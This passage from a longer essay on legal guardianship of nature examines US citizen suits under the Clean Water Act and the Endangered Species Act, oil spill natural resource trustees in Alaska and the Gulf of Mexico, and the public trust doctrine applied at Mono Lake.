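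If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the tannery to obey its permit and can also fine it. The fines, called civil penalties, go to the US Treasury, not to the plaintiff or the river. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, describes an early proposal to give plaintiffs a share, which Congress left out of the Act. The judge can, however, make the tannery pay the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses. Before a judge can enter a settlement as a judgment, the two sides must send it to the EPA and the Attorney General and wait 45 days.

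The Endangered Species Act has a similar procedure, set out in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 11. Penalties and Enforcement*. "Any person" may sue after giving the violator and the Secretary of the Interior 60 days' notice. In a citizen suit, the judge can order the violation stopped but cannot impose a fine. Both statutes also allow suits against the responsible official for failing to perform certain mandatory duties, but not for making a poor decision where the law gives the official discretion.

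"Any person" includes people who want less protection for a species. Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged limits on their water supply that were meant to protect two kinds of fish. In 1997 the Supreme Court let them sue under the citizen-suit provision. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Court ruled that the provision was not reserved for plaintiffs who wanted to preserve species. The Act therefore opens the courts to people on both sides of a dispute about an endangered fish rather than giving the fish a guardian.

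### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would flood about 16,500 acres, including good farmland and the sites of Cherokee towns. The TVA expected the dam to bring lakeside development, flood control and enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), available in the legal archive Justia, describes what happened next.

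In 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, discovered the snail darter, a three-inch perch. It ate almost nothing but snails, which need clean gravel, and its only known home was the stretch of river that the reservoir would cover. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required federal agencies to ensure that no action they authorised, funded or carried out would jeopardise a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The dam's opponents asked the Secretary of the Interior to list the darter, which he did in 1975, and they filed a citizen suit in February 1976.

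The trial judge found that the dam would probably threaten the darter's survival but refused to stop it because the project was about 80 per cent complete, abandoning it would waste some $53 million, and Congress had kept funding it while knowing about the fish. The appeals court reversed. It did not think a court could work out how much spending on a dam would outweigh the loss of a species. It ordered the TVA to stop until Congress exempted the dam or the government either took the darter off the list or redrew its critical habitat.

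The Supreme Court upheld that order in June 1978, by six votes to three. By then Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Act made no exception for projects already under way, and that Congress had not repealed it for Tellico merely by approving the TVA's budget.

Probably no one else would have brought this case. The Department of the Interior had listed the fish and tried to negotiate with the TVA, but federal agencies do not normally sue one another.

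Congress then created a cabinet-level committee with power to grant exemptions, and the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers got an exemption through Congress anyway, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* recounts. The TVA closed the gates on November 29, 1979. Biologists had moved some darters to other rivers, where they survived, so a writer in The New York Review of Books was premature in calling the darter the first creature that people had deliberately consigned to oblivion. The government later changed the species' status from endangered to threatened, and took it off the list in 2022.

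The free-flowing river was gone, however. The same writer complained that the fish had distracted the public from many better reasons not to build the dam. The opponents' lawyers had little choice but to rely on the fish, because the Act protected the darter and no statute flatly forbade the TVA to flood a river valley. A guardian for the Little Tennessee could not have accepted moving the fish to another river as a solution, though a guardian for the snail darter might reasonably have done so.

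### Lujan and the limits on Congress

In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not allow Congress to let someone who has never seen a snail darter sue to protect it, even though the phrase "any person" suggests that they could. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2020) collects the main opinions and some early reactions.

A federal agency whose project might harm a listed species must first consult the Secretary of the Interior. In 1986 the government stopped requiring this for projects abroad, and the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife sued. It relied on two members for standing. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where the United States was helping to repair the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of an American-funded development in Sri Lanka, hoping to see elephants and leopards. Both wanted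 to return. When the government asked Skilbred when she would go, she said that Sri Lanka was in a civil war and that she would not go the next year.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. He also refused to extend standing to everyone with an interest in seeing or studying a threatened species, or everyone who worked with one.

The appeals court had offered a further argument. By letting any person sue, it reasoned, Congress had given everyone a right to have officials consult, and officials who failed to do so violated that right. Scalia replied that a complaint every citizen shares equally is not a "case" or "controversy". He added that the Constitution makes the President responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. If Congress could turn the public's interest in lawful government into a personal right for everyone,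 judges would end up supervising the executive in the President's place. (Ecuador, by contrast, lets anyone sue for nature.)

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined this part of Scalia's opinion but wrote separately that Congress could define new kinds of injury, as long as it identified the injury and connected it to the people entitled to sue. In his view, the Endangered Species Act did not meet this test because it merely allowed "any person" to sue. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, called the decision "a slash-and-burn expedition through the law of environmental standing."

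The legal scholar Cass Sunstein soon gave a calmer assessment, which proved more accurate. He wrote that people who used a threatened place could still sue, and that only people with no connection to it were shut out. But establishing a connection costs money. Gardner observes that large organisations adapted by moving to cases where standing was easier to show, or by creating it, for instance by buying a plane ticket to the Everglades. Small local groups found it harder to adapt.

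Scalia mentioned one possible exception, in which Congress creates a private interest by offering a cash bounty to the winner of a suit against a private party. A stranger seeking the bounty might therefore have standing, while a biologist who had spent a career studying the species but had no trip planned would not.

### Laidlaw and the swimmers who stayed out of the river

In 1986 Laidlaw Environmental Services bought a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina that discharged treated water into the North Tyger River. Laidlaw repeatedly released more mercury than its permit allowed. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, relate that when Friends of the Earth gave notice in 1992 that it would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead. The company and the state settled within the 60-day notice period. The trial judge decided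 that the state's suit was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit go ahead.

The judge fined Laidlaw $405,800 but found no proof that its violations had harmed the environment or anyone's health. The company argued that the plaintiffs had therefore suffered no injury. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2000, by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that standing depends on injury to the plaintiff, not injury to the environment. Members of the plaintiff groups had sworn that they wanted to fish, swim, camp and picnic at the river but stayed away because of its smell and their fear of pollutants. Ginsburg thought it entirely reasonable for people to avoid a river that a company was continuously and illegally polluting.

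Laidlaw also argued that a fine paid to the Treasury did not help the swimmers. Ginsburg answered that it helped them by discouraging the company from polluting again.

Under *Lujan* and *Laidlaw*, a court considers harm to the person suing before it considers harm to the river. Oddly, this means a swimmer who is reasonably afraid to enter a popular river can sue a company for breaking its permit, even if the violation did no measurable harm to the river. But if a company kills every fish in a stream that nobody visits, a court will turn away a stranger who objects.

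Katherine Burke, a legal writer, describes the case of Thomas Rider, an elephant handler who left the Ringling Brothers circus because its staff chained and beat the elephants. He sued under the Endangered Species Act, which allows a person to sue only "on his own behalf". To get into court, Rider had to show how the elephants' treatment had harmed him.

Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, said the majority had made the injury requirement "a sham". He was right that worry is a weak form of injury. But permits exist partly so that nobody has to trace specific harm to a specific discharge, and requiring proof of ecological damage would have brought that burden back. The more serious defect is that no one has standing to sue over a stream nobody visits, even if there is ample proof of damage. The 2026 National Trust ruling could make this defect worse if judges stop granting standing to people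 who only look at a place.

### How many suits there are, and who brings them

Citizen suits are rarer than their reputation suggests. Gardner reports that before 1980 environmental groups filed fewer than ten Clean Water Act cases a year against polluting companies. Companies brought many of the other early cases to challenge the EPA's attempts to reduce pollution. Courts still rarely decide more than 20 citizen suits a year, while the EPA reported an average of 255 settlements a year between 2000 and 2005. This comparison understates private enforcement because many disputes settle or end soon after the notice letter, so Gardner studied the letters as well as the lawsuits.

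Interest groups and other repeat plaintiffs bring the large majority of the Clean Water Act suits. They are more likely than one-time plaintiffs to follow a notice letter with a lawsuit, and more likely to win or to get a favourable settlement. In a separate set of citizen suits, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that almost 40 per cent of the claims were procedural, about whether someone had followed the required steps, which they take as a sign of the practical limits on what plaintiffs can do.

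Most of the Endangered Species Act cases above were against federal agencies, while Clean Water Act plaintiffs often sue companies. In California, these plaintiffs have concentrated on industrial sites where rain washes pollutants into rivers and drains.

On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear two companies' petitions to narrow citizen-suit enforcement, one under the Clean Water Act and one under the Clean Air Act, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Cases Seeking to Narrow Citizen Suit Enforcement* reports. Frantz Ward's *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks*, a law firm's briefing for companies, advises them to expect detailed personal accounts of spoiled recreation and scenery in these suits. But regulatory rollbacks can also weaken citizen suits, because a citizen can enforce only the duties that a statute, rule or permit contains. Agu and colleagues list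 several proposals from 2025 that would reduce those duties without changing the citizen-suit provisions.

### Private enforcers and public control

Supporters of citizen suits argue that officials often have the power to stop pollution but do not use it. Senator Philip Hart of Michigan made this argument about Lake Superior at a Senate hearing in 1971. He said that federal authorities had strong legal remedies, while the people who cared most about the lake had none and could only watch the algae spread.

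Gardner's results count against one part of this argument, the claim that citizens mainly step in for idle officials. Interest groups are significantly less likely to sue where the EPA has taken little enforcement action, and also where the judges are conservative. One reason may be that groups rely heavily on evidence of pollution that federal regulators have gathered. On this evidence, citizen suits supplement an active agency better than they replace an inactive one. If the surge that Frantz Ward describes is real, groups may now be responding to the federal retreat more than they did in the past.

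Adelman and Glicksman (2020) found that plaintiffs suing under the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act filed overwhelmingly in places where public concern about the environment was highest and rarely where it was lowest. This weakens the complaint that outsiders impose these suits on unwilling communities, but it also means that a river whose neighbours care little about it is likely to go undefended.

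In his *Laidlaw* dissent, Scalia argued against citizen suits, calling a plaintiff who seeks fines for the Treasury a "self-appointed mini-EPA". He argued that a national group can choose its target, find a member nearby and threaten a large fine to obtain a settlement that pays for environmental projects the group likes. The EPA can prevent this only by suing the company itself, so elected officials lose the power to decide that a minor violation is not worth a lawsuit.

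Lawyers' fees add to the suspicion. Jansma (2026), writing for a law firm's site on stormwater defence, describes California's stormwater suits as a recurring business for a few environmental groups and even fewer law firms. The lawyers usually cover their own time and costs upfront and expect the defendant to repay them. Jansma has an obvious interest, but a lawyer paid this way does have reason to pursue violations that are easy to prove over those that do more harm.

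These critics don't mention some safeguards. Public officials set the permit limits, a judge decides whether the company broke them, and the government can object to a proposed consent judgment during the 45-day review period. The projects Scalia disliked are also one of the few ways for money from a Clean Water Act case to reach a river, because any fine goes to the Treasury. Still, no one has to ask the people who live along the river which project it needs or whether the group should settle. Nor can a court dismiss Friends of the Earth for neglecting the river, as it could dismiss Stone's guardian, because the group was never appointed as the river's guardian.

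Kennedy joined the majority in *Laidlaw* but left open whether Congress may let private people pursue public fines, given the President's duty to enforce the law. Judges are now asking the same question about a related kind of case, the *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money. On November 13, 2026, two judges of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote that such suits may be unconstitutional, as Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues (2026) report. They were commenting on a fraud case that had been dismissed at the government's request. The objection is stronger for Clean Water Act suits, because the government has no comparable right to end them. But a citizen plaintiff has to show a personal injury and keeps none of the fine, so the suit looks less like a private person doing the government's job for pay.

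## The oil spill trustees of Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico

When a citizen suit under the Clean Water Act ends in a fine, the money goes to the Treasury. Two other federal laws, the Superfund law of 1980 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, make a polluter pay to repair the damaged place. The first covers hazardous substances, and Congress passed the second a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under both laws, government officials called natural resource trustees recover natural resource damages, the money a polluter owes for restoring or replacing injured public natural resources. By 2010, Stone had come to prefer a similar arrangement, in which a statute names the trustees in advance.

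### Who the trustees are

Under the U.S. Code's *Natural resources* section, the President chooses the federal trustees for oil spills, each governor chooses the state and local ones, and the governing body of an Indian tribe chooses the tribal ones. State trustees normally head environmental protection or wildlife agencies, according to the Department of the Interior's *Trustees and Trusteeship*. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *Louisiana Restoration Area* (2026) shows that on the Louisiana coast, the state's representative works with officials from the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture, the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

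The trustees are officials who by law act "on behalf of the public" or of a tribe. The Gulf of Mexico is therefore closer to property they look after for people than to a ward. People can benefit from it in ways that don't help fish. For example, the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council (2026), which coordinates restoration in the Gulf, includes access to outdoor recreation among its aims.

Unlike the plaintiffs in a citizen suit, trustees do not have to find a swimmer or a birdwatcher whom the spill harmed. But nobody else can make their claim, so if they overlook a ruined marsh or settle for too little, a conservation group cannot collect the damages instead.

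### From the spill to the restoration plan

At a hazardous waste site, the EPA leads the cleanup, and the trustees recover the further cost of returning nature to the condition it would have been in without the pollution. Under the Superfund rules, they first check whether a spill may have harmed natural resources. If so, they plan a study of the harm, then measure it, put a dollar value on it and send the polluter a demand for payment. If they followed the official rules, a court presumes that their figure is right unless the polluter disproves it.

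After an oil spill, the polluter owes the cost of restoring or replacing what it harmed, which is the measure Stone suggested in 1972. It also owes the loss in value until the restoration is complete and the cost of assessing the damage. If a marsh takes ten years to regrow, the polluter pays for the replanting and for the public's loss during those ten years.

The trustees keep the money in a trust account and can spend it without a further vote of Congress, but only on assessing and restoring the damaged resources. Before adopting a restoration plan, they must give public notice, offer a hearing and consider all comments. Anyone can sue a federal trustee who neglects a mandatory duty, but this right to sue does not cover state trustees or choices the law leaves to a trustee's discretion.

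### The price of a fur seal

In 1986 the Department of the Interior issued Superfund rules that would have made many of these claims much smaller. A polluter would owe the cost of restoring the resource or its lost "use value", whichever was less. Where a resource had a market price, that price set its use value. Ten states and three environmental organisations challenged the rules.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the challenge in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior* (1989). Judges Wald, Robinson and Mikva imagined a spill that kills a rookery of fur seals. Under Interior's rule, the polluter would owe the market value of the pelts, about $15 each, however much it cost to bring the seals back.

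Interior reasoned that the owner of a car worth $5,000 before a crash should not spend $8,000 repairing it, but should take the $5,000 and buy a similar car. The judges agreed that restoration could sometimes cost too much, but they did not accept that it did so whenever it cost more than the resource's use value. The statute lets trustees spend damages only on restoring the resource, replacing it or acquiring an equivalent. If damages usually fell short of that cost, trustees would have to abandon projects halfway or ask taxpayers for the rest, and the judges did not believe Congress had intended either. The comparison with the car also fails because there is no market for seal rookeries.

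The court struck down the "lesser of" rule and the reliance on market prices. Restoration cost became the normal measure of damages, and trustees could also claim for losses during the period before recovery. The court would still let Interior excuse a polluter from full restoration where the work was impossible or its cost was grossly disproportionate to the use value.

### Asking households what they would pay

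The *Ohio* ruling also let trustees claim for passive use, the value people place on a wild coast they may never visit. Passive use doesn't show up in what people buy or where they travel, so economists ask about it in surveys. The method is called contingent valuation because the answers depend on the situation the interviewer describes.

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports the survey that Alaska commissioned for its case against Exxon. The Exxon Valdez had spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in March 1989. Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and spoke to 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each. They described the Sound and the damage, including the deaths of 75,000 to 150,000 birds. They then described a ten-year programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through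 the Sound and prevent another such spill. For the main question, they asked each respondent whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a one-time extra tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, with different respondents hearing different amounts. They then asked everyone a second question with a higher or lower sum.

At $10, 67 per cent of respondents were in favour, and at $120, 34 per cent were. The economists estimated that the median household would pay about $30, and multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. They considered this a lower bound because they had counted "not sure" as a no, shown no photographs of oiled birds, and used the median rather than the higher mean. A cautious estimate of the mean would have given $4.87 billion.

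Another estimate put the value of lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. Nearly all of the $2.8 billion therefore came from people who had not lost a holiday or fishing trip. Someone in Georgia who cared about the Sound but did not plan to visit would have lacked standing to sue over it, yet their $30 counted towards the damages.

The oil industry attacked the method, and Exxon sponsored a conference volume of criticism. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* records the complaint that such values make damage claims arbitrary. One objection is that nobody in the survey has to pay. Another is that respondents may be expressing general goodwill towards nature, in which case they would offer much the same for one bay as for ten. NOAA asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to review the method. The panel concluded in 1993 that these surveys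 could provide useful information if they followed strict guidelines, most of which Alaska's survey had already met. But everyone in Alaska's survey had heard the same account of the damage, so the survey could not directly test whether people would pay more to prevent a worse spill.

BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster released about 134 million gallons of oil in 2010. Between October 2013 and July 2014, economists working for the Gulf trustees had interviewers ask 3,656 adults whether they would vote for a programme to prevent a similar spill, at a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. Some respondents, chosen at random, heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. At every tax level, more people voted for the programme after hearing the longer list. The lower-bound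 estimate of average willingness to pay was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Across 112.6 million households, the second figure comes to $17.2 billion.

This is good evidence that respondents were listening, but the difference is only $17, and economists still dispute how large it should have been. Many may have thought the marshes and birds were reason enough to vote yes.

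Both surveys measured how much American households cared and how much they could afford. They could not show what the Gulf or the Sound needed. In the Alaska survey, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more, so an identical spill off a poorer country would probably have produced a lower figure. A species unknown to respondents adds nothing to the total unless the interviewer mentions it.

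### Habitat equivalency analysis

Trustees can also work out how much new habitat would make up for what the public lost, without asking anyone about money. They start with the services a habitat provides, such as sheltering young fish or slowing waves, and estimate what share of them the spill removed in each year. They count later years for less, usually by 3 per cent a year, because people generally prefer to have a benefit sooner. The calculation has three steps:

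Loss = Σ (A × Lₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Gain per new acre = Σ Gₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

New acres needed = Loss ÷ Gain per new acre

Here A is the number of acres harmed, Lₜ is the share of services lost in year t, Gₜ is the share a newly built acre provides in year t, and r is the discount rate. Σ means the trustees add up the results for all years. The loss is measured in discounted acre-years, where one acre-year is all the services a healthy acre provides in a year.

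Suppose oil damages 100 acres of salt marsh, which recovers fully after three years.

| Year | Share of services lost | Acre-years lost | Discounted at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 18.9 |
| Total | | 120 | 117.7 |

The trustees plan to plant new marsh on bare mud. They expect it to provide no services until year 5, and then half the services of a healthy marsh for 20 years. After discounting, each new acre is worth 6.6 acre-years. Dividing the 117.7 acre-years lost by 6.6 gives about 18 acres, and the polluter pays the full cost of building them.

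The required acreage depends heavily on the assumptions. If the new marsh provides only a quarter of the services of a healthy one, the polluter has to build 36 acres. The requirement is 12 acres with no discounting and 28 acres at a discount rate of 7 per cent, because most of the harm comes before most of the benefit.

A guardian would probably prefer this method to a survey because it measures the loss in marsh and compensates for it with new marsh. It works less well for animals such as killer whales, which people cannot replace by planting. Carson and colleagues also doubt that it avoids the question of money. They think trustees cannot know how much new habitat would fully compensate the public without knowing how much the public valued what it lost.

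### What Exxon and BP paid

Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon in 1991 for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution, a little over a third of the survey figure. Exxon also spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration. Counting all of that as compensation would bring its total to roughly the survey figure, but much of the work was removing oil, which does not make up for dead birds, and the trustees did not control that money.

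BP's settlement of April 2016 came to $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resource damages, about half of the survey's estimate of $17.2 billion. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the survey affected it.

These gaps do not prove that the trustees settled for too little. The surveys measured what people would pay to prevent a spill, while a court would have started from the cost of restoration. The trustees also avoided the risk of losing at trial. This risk was considerable in Alaska, because it was unclear whether an old rule of maritime law would limit damages to the value of the ship and its cargo.

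### Alaska's recovery list

In 1994 the Alaska trustees, a council of state and federal officials, adopted a restoration plan and a list of what the spill had injured. They aimed to return each item on the list to the condition it would have been in without the spill. This goal was hard to apply because there had been few surveys before 1989 and the Sound would have changed anyway.

The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council published its last full update in the *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Restoration Plan* (2014). After 25 years, 15 of the 28 natural and archaeological resources on its list had recovered and four more very likely had. Bald eagles were first, in 1996, followed by river otters, pink and sockeye salmon, harbour seals and, in 2014, sea otters. Pacific herring, pigeon guillemots (a diving seabird), marbled murrelets and a group of killer whales called AT1 were not recovering. The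 council admitted that most recoveries had taken much longer than it had projected. The same year, an Exxon Mobil adviser quoted in The Spokesman-Review described "a very solid, complete recovery", which the trustees' list contradicts.

More recent monitoring results are mixed. Suryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Gulf Watch Alaska Long-Term Research and Monitoring of Marine Conditions*, report no significant change since 2014 in the numbers of AT1 killer whales, guillemots or murrelets. The AB pod, another group of killer whales, was recovering in 2014 but has since declined. Some oil remains in the beaches, and its condition has hardly changed. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's bird survey estimated 2,696 pigeon guillemots in Prince William Sound in 2025, compared with 6,625 in 1991, although the 1991 figure is very uncertain.

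Herring fishing resumed in 2024 for the first time since 1999. The spawning stock is above the level at which managers allow fishing, but far below its size before it collapsed in the 1990s.

The trustees' contribution to the recovery is difficult to determine. Eagles were breeding normally again by 1990, before Exxon settled. A marine heatwave from 2014 to 2016 changed the numbers of several species, which made the effects of the oil harder to separate from other causes. Some of the early cleanup did damage. Crews washed beaches with hot water at high pressure, and littleneck and butter clams were still scarcer on some washed shores in 1997.

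The trustees spent the settlement on habitat protection, research and monitoring, repositories for archaeological finds, and other projects. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council says it has given the Prince William Sound Science Center more than $56.5 million since 1992, including $23.45 million for new buildings. Research may help managers protect herring, but constructing buildings is very different from the dredging and restocking that Stone had in mind. On October 31, 2026, the council had $54.9 million left, all of it already allocated to projects running to 2031.

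### The Gulf, ten years after the settlement

The Gulf trustees took six years to reach an $8.8 billion settlement, which BP is paying in annual instalments over 15 years. In December 2026 the company put $6.1 billion into an irrevocable trust to cover its remaining payments for natural resource damages, penalties and the claims of five states (MarineLink, *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments*, 2026). This should protect the trustees if BP runs into financial trouble.

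The Deepwater Horizon trustees have committed $3.34 billion to 384 projects and other activities in the 16 years since the spill, according to their *2025 Annual Reports* (2026). That is 38 per cent of the settlement, though some of the remaining money has yet to arrive. Under their latest plan for the open ocean, described in *Open Ocean Restoration Area* (2026), the trustees will spend more than $210 million on ten projects for sea turtles, fish and other marine life. The projects include protecting nesting beaches and reducing the number of animals that fishing crews catch by accident. A separate plan will restore more than 2,400 acres of the Chandeleur Islands off Louisiana for birds, turtles and fish.

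The Gulf settlement fixed how much money would go to each area and each type of resource, so trustees cannot freely move funds from turtles to a more popular cause. The totals in their reports measure spending and do not show whether the Gulf has more turtles or dolphins than it would have had without the projects.

The largest project, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, would have let the Mississippi carry mud into a sinking marsh and rebuild it. Louisiana had committed $2.6 billion to it, according to Courthouse News. The fresh water would also have harmed oysters, shrimp and the bay's dolphins, which the oil had already injured. State officials cancelled the project in 2025, after the governor had objected to its cost and its effect on the fishing industry. Separate guardians for the marsh and the dolphins would probably have taken opposite sides on the diversion. The trustees had to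 consider the fishermen, who could vote, as well as the marsh and the dolphins.

### Officials with other duties

The Department of the Interior, one of the Gulf trustees, also leases the seabed to oil companies, and it had leased BP the site where the well blew out. The Forest Service was in a similar position at Mineral King. The department had a reason to make BP pay, but much less reason to ask whether its own decisions had contributed to the disaster.

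Trustees also depend on agencies whose budgets they do not control. Suryan and Hoffman describe how staff cuts and restrictions across the federal government disrupted the Alaska monitoring in 2025. Four lead scientists on the shoreline team left before the field season, and the team could not complete its usual sampling in Kenai Fjords National Park. Another team lost the staff for its September survey of the small fish that whales and seabirds eat. These general cuts to the federal workforce were enough to weaken the monitoring, even though the settlement money was still there. Stone had worried about a different threat, that a hostile administration would appoint bad trustees.

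Outside scrutiny is also limited. An accountant checks how money moves through the Alaska council's funds. A public advisory committee comments on the council's plans but can only advise, and its autumn 2026 meeting was cancelled and not rescheduled.

A more basic limit is that trustees can make a claim only once a spill has happened or is about to happen. The prospect of a large bill may still make companies more careful. Carson and colleagues suggested in 2003 that this might explain why the United States had had no extremely large oil spill since the Exxon Valdez. The law may have prevented other spills, but it did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, which released about twelve times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez.

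After 1989 the Coast Guard introduced tanker escorts much like those in the Alaska survey. Once, when a tanker leaving Valdez had trouble with its steering, its escort pushed it away from the rocks with about 100 feet to spare. Valdez had safeguards before the spill too, but they weakened over the years, partly because they were expensive and no serious accident had occurred. A guardian with a duty to protect the Sound could have objected at the time. The trustees' agencies may have had other powers to intervene, but as trustees they had nothing to claim until a ship was in trouble.

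## Mono Lake and the state as trustee of its waters

Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain waters and shores in trust for the public. Unlike the oil spill trustees, the state has a duty to protect them before any damage is done, including when it decides how much water a city may take from the streams that feed a lake. The doctrine's best-known environmental use is at Mono Lake, a salt lake east of the Sierra Nevada in California, where a lawsuit led to deep cuts in the water that Los Angeles could take.

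### The public trust doctrine

Roman law treated the air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to everyone. English judges developed this into the idea that the Crown held tidal waters and the land under them as trustee for the people. American states took over this role when they joined the Union, and their courts extended the trust to non-tidal navigable lakes and rivers.

The leading American case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). Illinois had given a railroad company 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, nearly the whole Chicago waterfront, and four years later it tried to take the land back. The US Supreme Court allowed this. The justices reasoned that a state could part with plots for wharves and docks, because those help people use the water, but that no legislature could give away an entire harbour and leave later legislatures unable to protect it.

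Courts had mostly used the doctrine to protect shipping, trade and fishing. In 1970 Joseph Sax, an American law professor, argued in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* that it could protect the environment too. He wrote that it gave the public a legal right they could enforce against their own government, and that judges could adapt it to new concerns such as pollution. A year later California's highest court held that the public uses protected by the trust include keeping tidelands in their natural state, as habitat and scenery. *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake* credits Tim Such, a Berkeley student influenced by Sax's article, with first suggesting that lawyers try the doctrine there.

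### Los Angeles takes the streams

Mountain streams bring fresh water into Mono Lake, but the lake has no outlet, so salt stays behind when the water evaporates. No fish live in the lake, but brine shrimp and alkali flies do, and they feed vast numbers of nesting and migrating birds.

According to the California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP) applied in 1940 to take virtually the entire flow of four of the five main streams feeding Mono Lake. Local people protested that the lake would fall. State water officials thought this unfortunate but granted the permits because domestic supply was by statute the highest use of water. They wrote that "there is apparently nothing that this office can do to prevent it". In 1974 their successors issued permanent licences without a hearing.

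LADWP took about 57,000 acre-feet of water a year until it finished a second aqueduct in 1970, then nearly 100,000 a year over the next decade. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) By 1979 the lake was 43 feet lower and had shrunk from 85 square miles to 60. Negit Island, once the gulls' most popular nesting site, had become a peninsula, and coyotes walked out to the nests. In 1981, 95 per cent of the gull chicks that hatched at the lake died before maturity. The city suggested other causes for the deaths, such as warmer weather.

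### The 1983 ruling

In May 1979 the National Audubon Society, Friends of the Earth, four landowners and a local campaign group called the Mono Lake Committee sued the city. The case moved to a federal court, where the judge asked California's courts whether the public trust limited the city's licences.

The court accepted neither side's argument. LADWP argued that its licences gave it a permanent right to the water, whatever happened to the lake. The plaintiffs argued that the trust came before all such licences and limited them, which implied that much of California was using its water unlawfully. The court held that the state may allow a diversion even when some harm to a lake is unavoidable, because California's cities and farms depend on water from distant streams. But officials must consider the harm before they approve the diversion, and must avoid or reduce it where feasible. They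 must keep supervising the diversion afterwards, and can change a licence if they learn more or needs change. No licence holder can acquire a vested right (one that the state cannot simply withdraw) to take water in a way that harms the trust.

LADWP argued that the trust did not cover the four streams because they were too small for boats. The court relied on an 1884 ruling against gold miners who washed 600,000 cubic yards of sand and gravel a year into a fork of the American River, raising the beds of the rivers downstream. The court reasoned that if the state can stop people from filling a navigable river with debris from upstream, it can also stop them from draining a navigable lake by diverting the streams that feed it.

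The justices found that no responsible body had ever weighed the city's needs against the lake's, and said that one should now do so. They did not decide how much water the lake should have.

The city also argued that only the state or federal government could bring the case, and rulings from 1904 and 1922 supported it. The court answered that any member of the public may sue over harm to the trust, as it had held in 1971. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to identify a person with firm plans to return to the lake, because everyone in California is a beneficiary of the trust and the federal courts' injury rule does not bind California courts. A grievance shared by all citizens, which was not enough in *Lujan*, is enough under California's doctrine.

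### The 1994 order

Eleven years passed before the State Water Board, which grants water rights in California, set new limits. Meanwhile, other courts ruled that LADWP had to leave enough water in the streams for fish, and from 1989 an injunction stopped the diversions whenever the lake was below 6,377 feet above sea level. According to the Mono Lake Committee, the board planned about 20 days of hearings and needed 43. Its five members then approved the limits unanimously, and nobody appealed.

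The State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin Water Right Decision 1631* (1994) set a target lake level of 6,392 feet. At that level, the water would cover enough bare lakebed to bring windblown dust within federal limits, protect the gulls' islands from coyotes, and dilute the salt enough for the shrimp and flies. The board acknowledged that no single level was best for everything. Restoring nearly all the lost waterfowl habitat would have required a level of more than 6,405 feet. The board rejected this partly because it would have left Los Angeles with less water, and partly because the lake would have flooded the most popular site for viewing tufa, the limestone towers that draw most visitors.

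Until the lake reaches 6,391 feet, the amount LADWP may take depends on the level:

| Lake level | Maximum diversion per year |
|---|---|
| Below 6,377 feet | None |
| 6,377 to 6,380 feet | 4,500 acre-feet |
| 6,380 to 6,391 feet | 16,000 acre-feet |

The board's computer models predicted that under these limits the lake would reach 6,390 feet in 18 or 28 years, depending on the assumed weather. They also predicted that the water reserved for fish would alone have raised the lake to that level in 29 to 44 years. The public trust limits were therefore meant to speed up a recovery that the fish rulings had already made likely. If the lake had not reached 6,391 feet by September 28, 2014, the board would hold a hearing on whether to change the licences again.

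### Nine feet short

| Date | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| 1941, when diversions began | 6,417 |
| 1982, the lowest level | 6,372 |
| Spring 1994 | about 6,375 |
| 2022 | about 6,378.5 |
| April 2025 | 6,383.3 |
| April 2026 | 6,382.75 |
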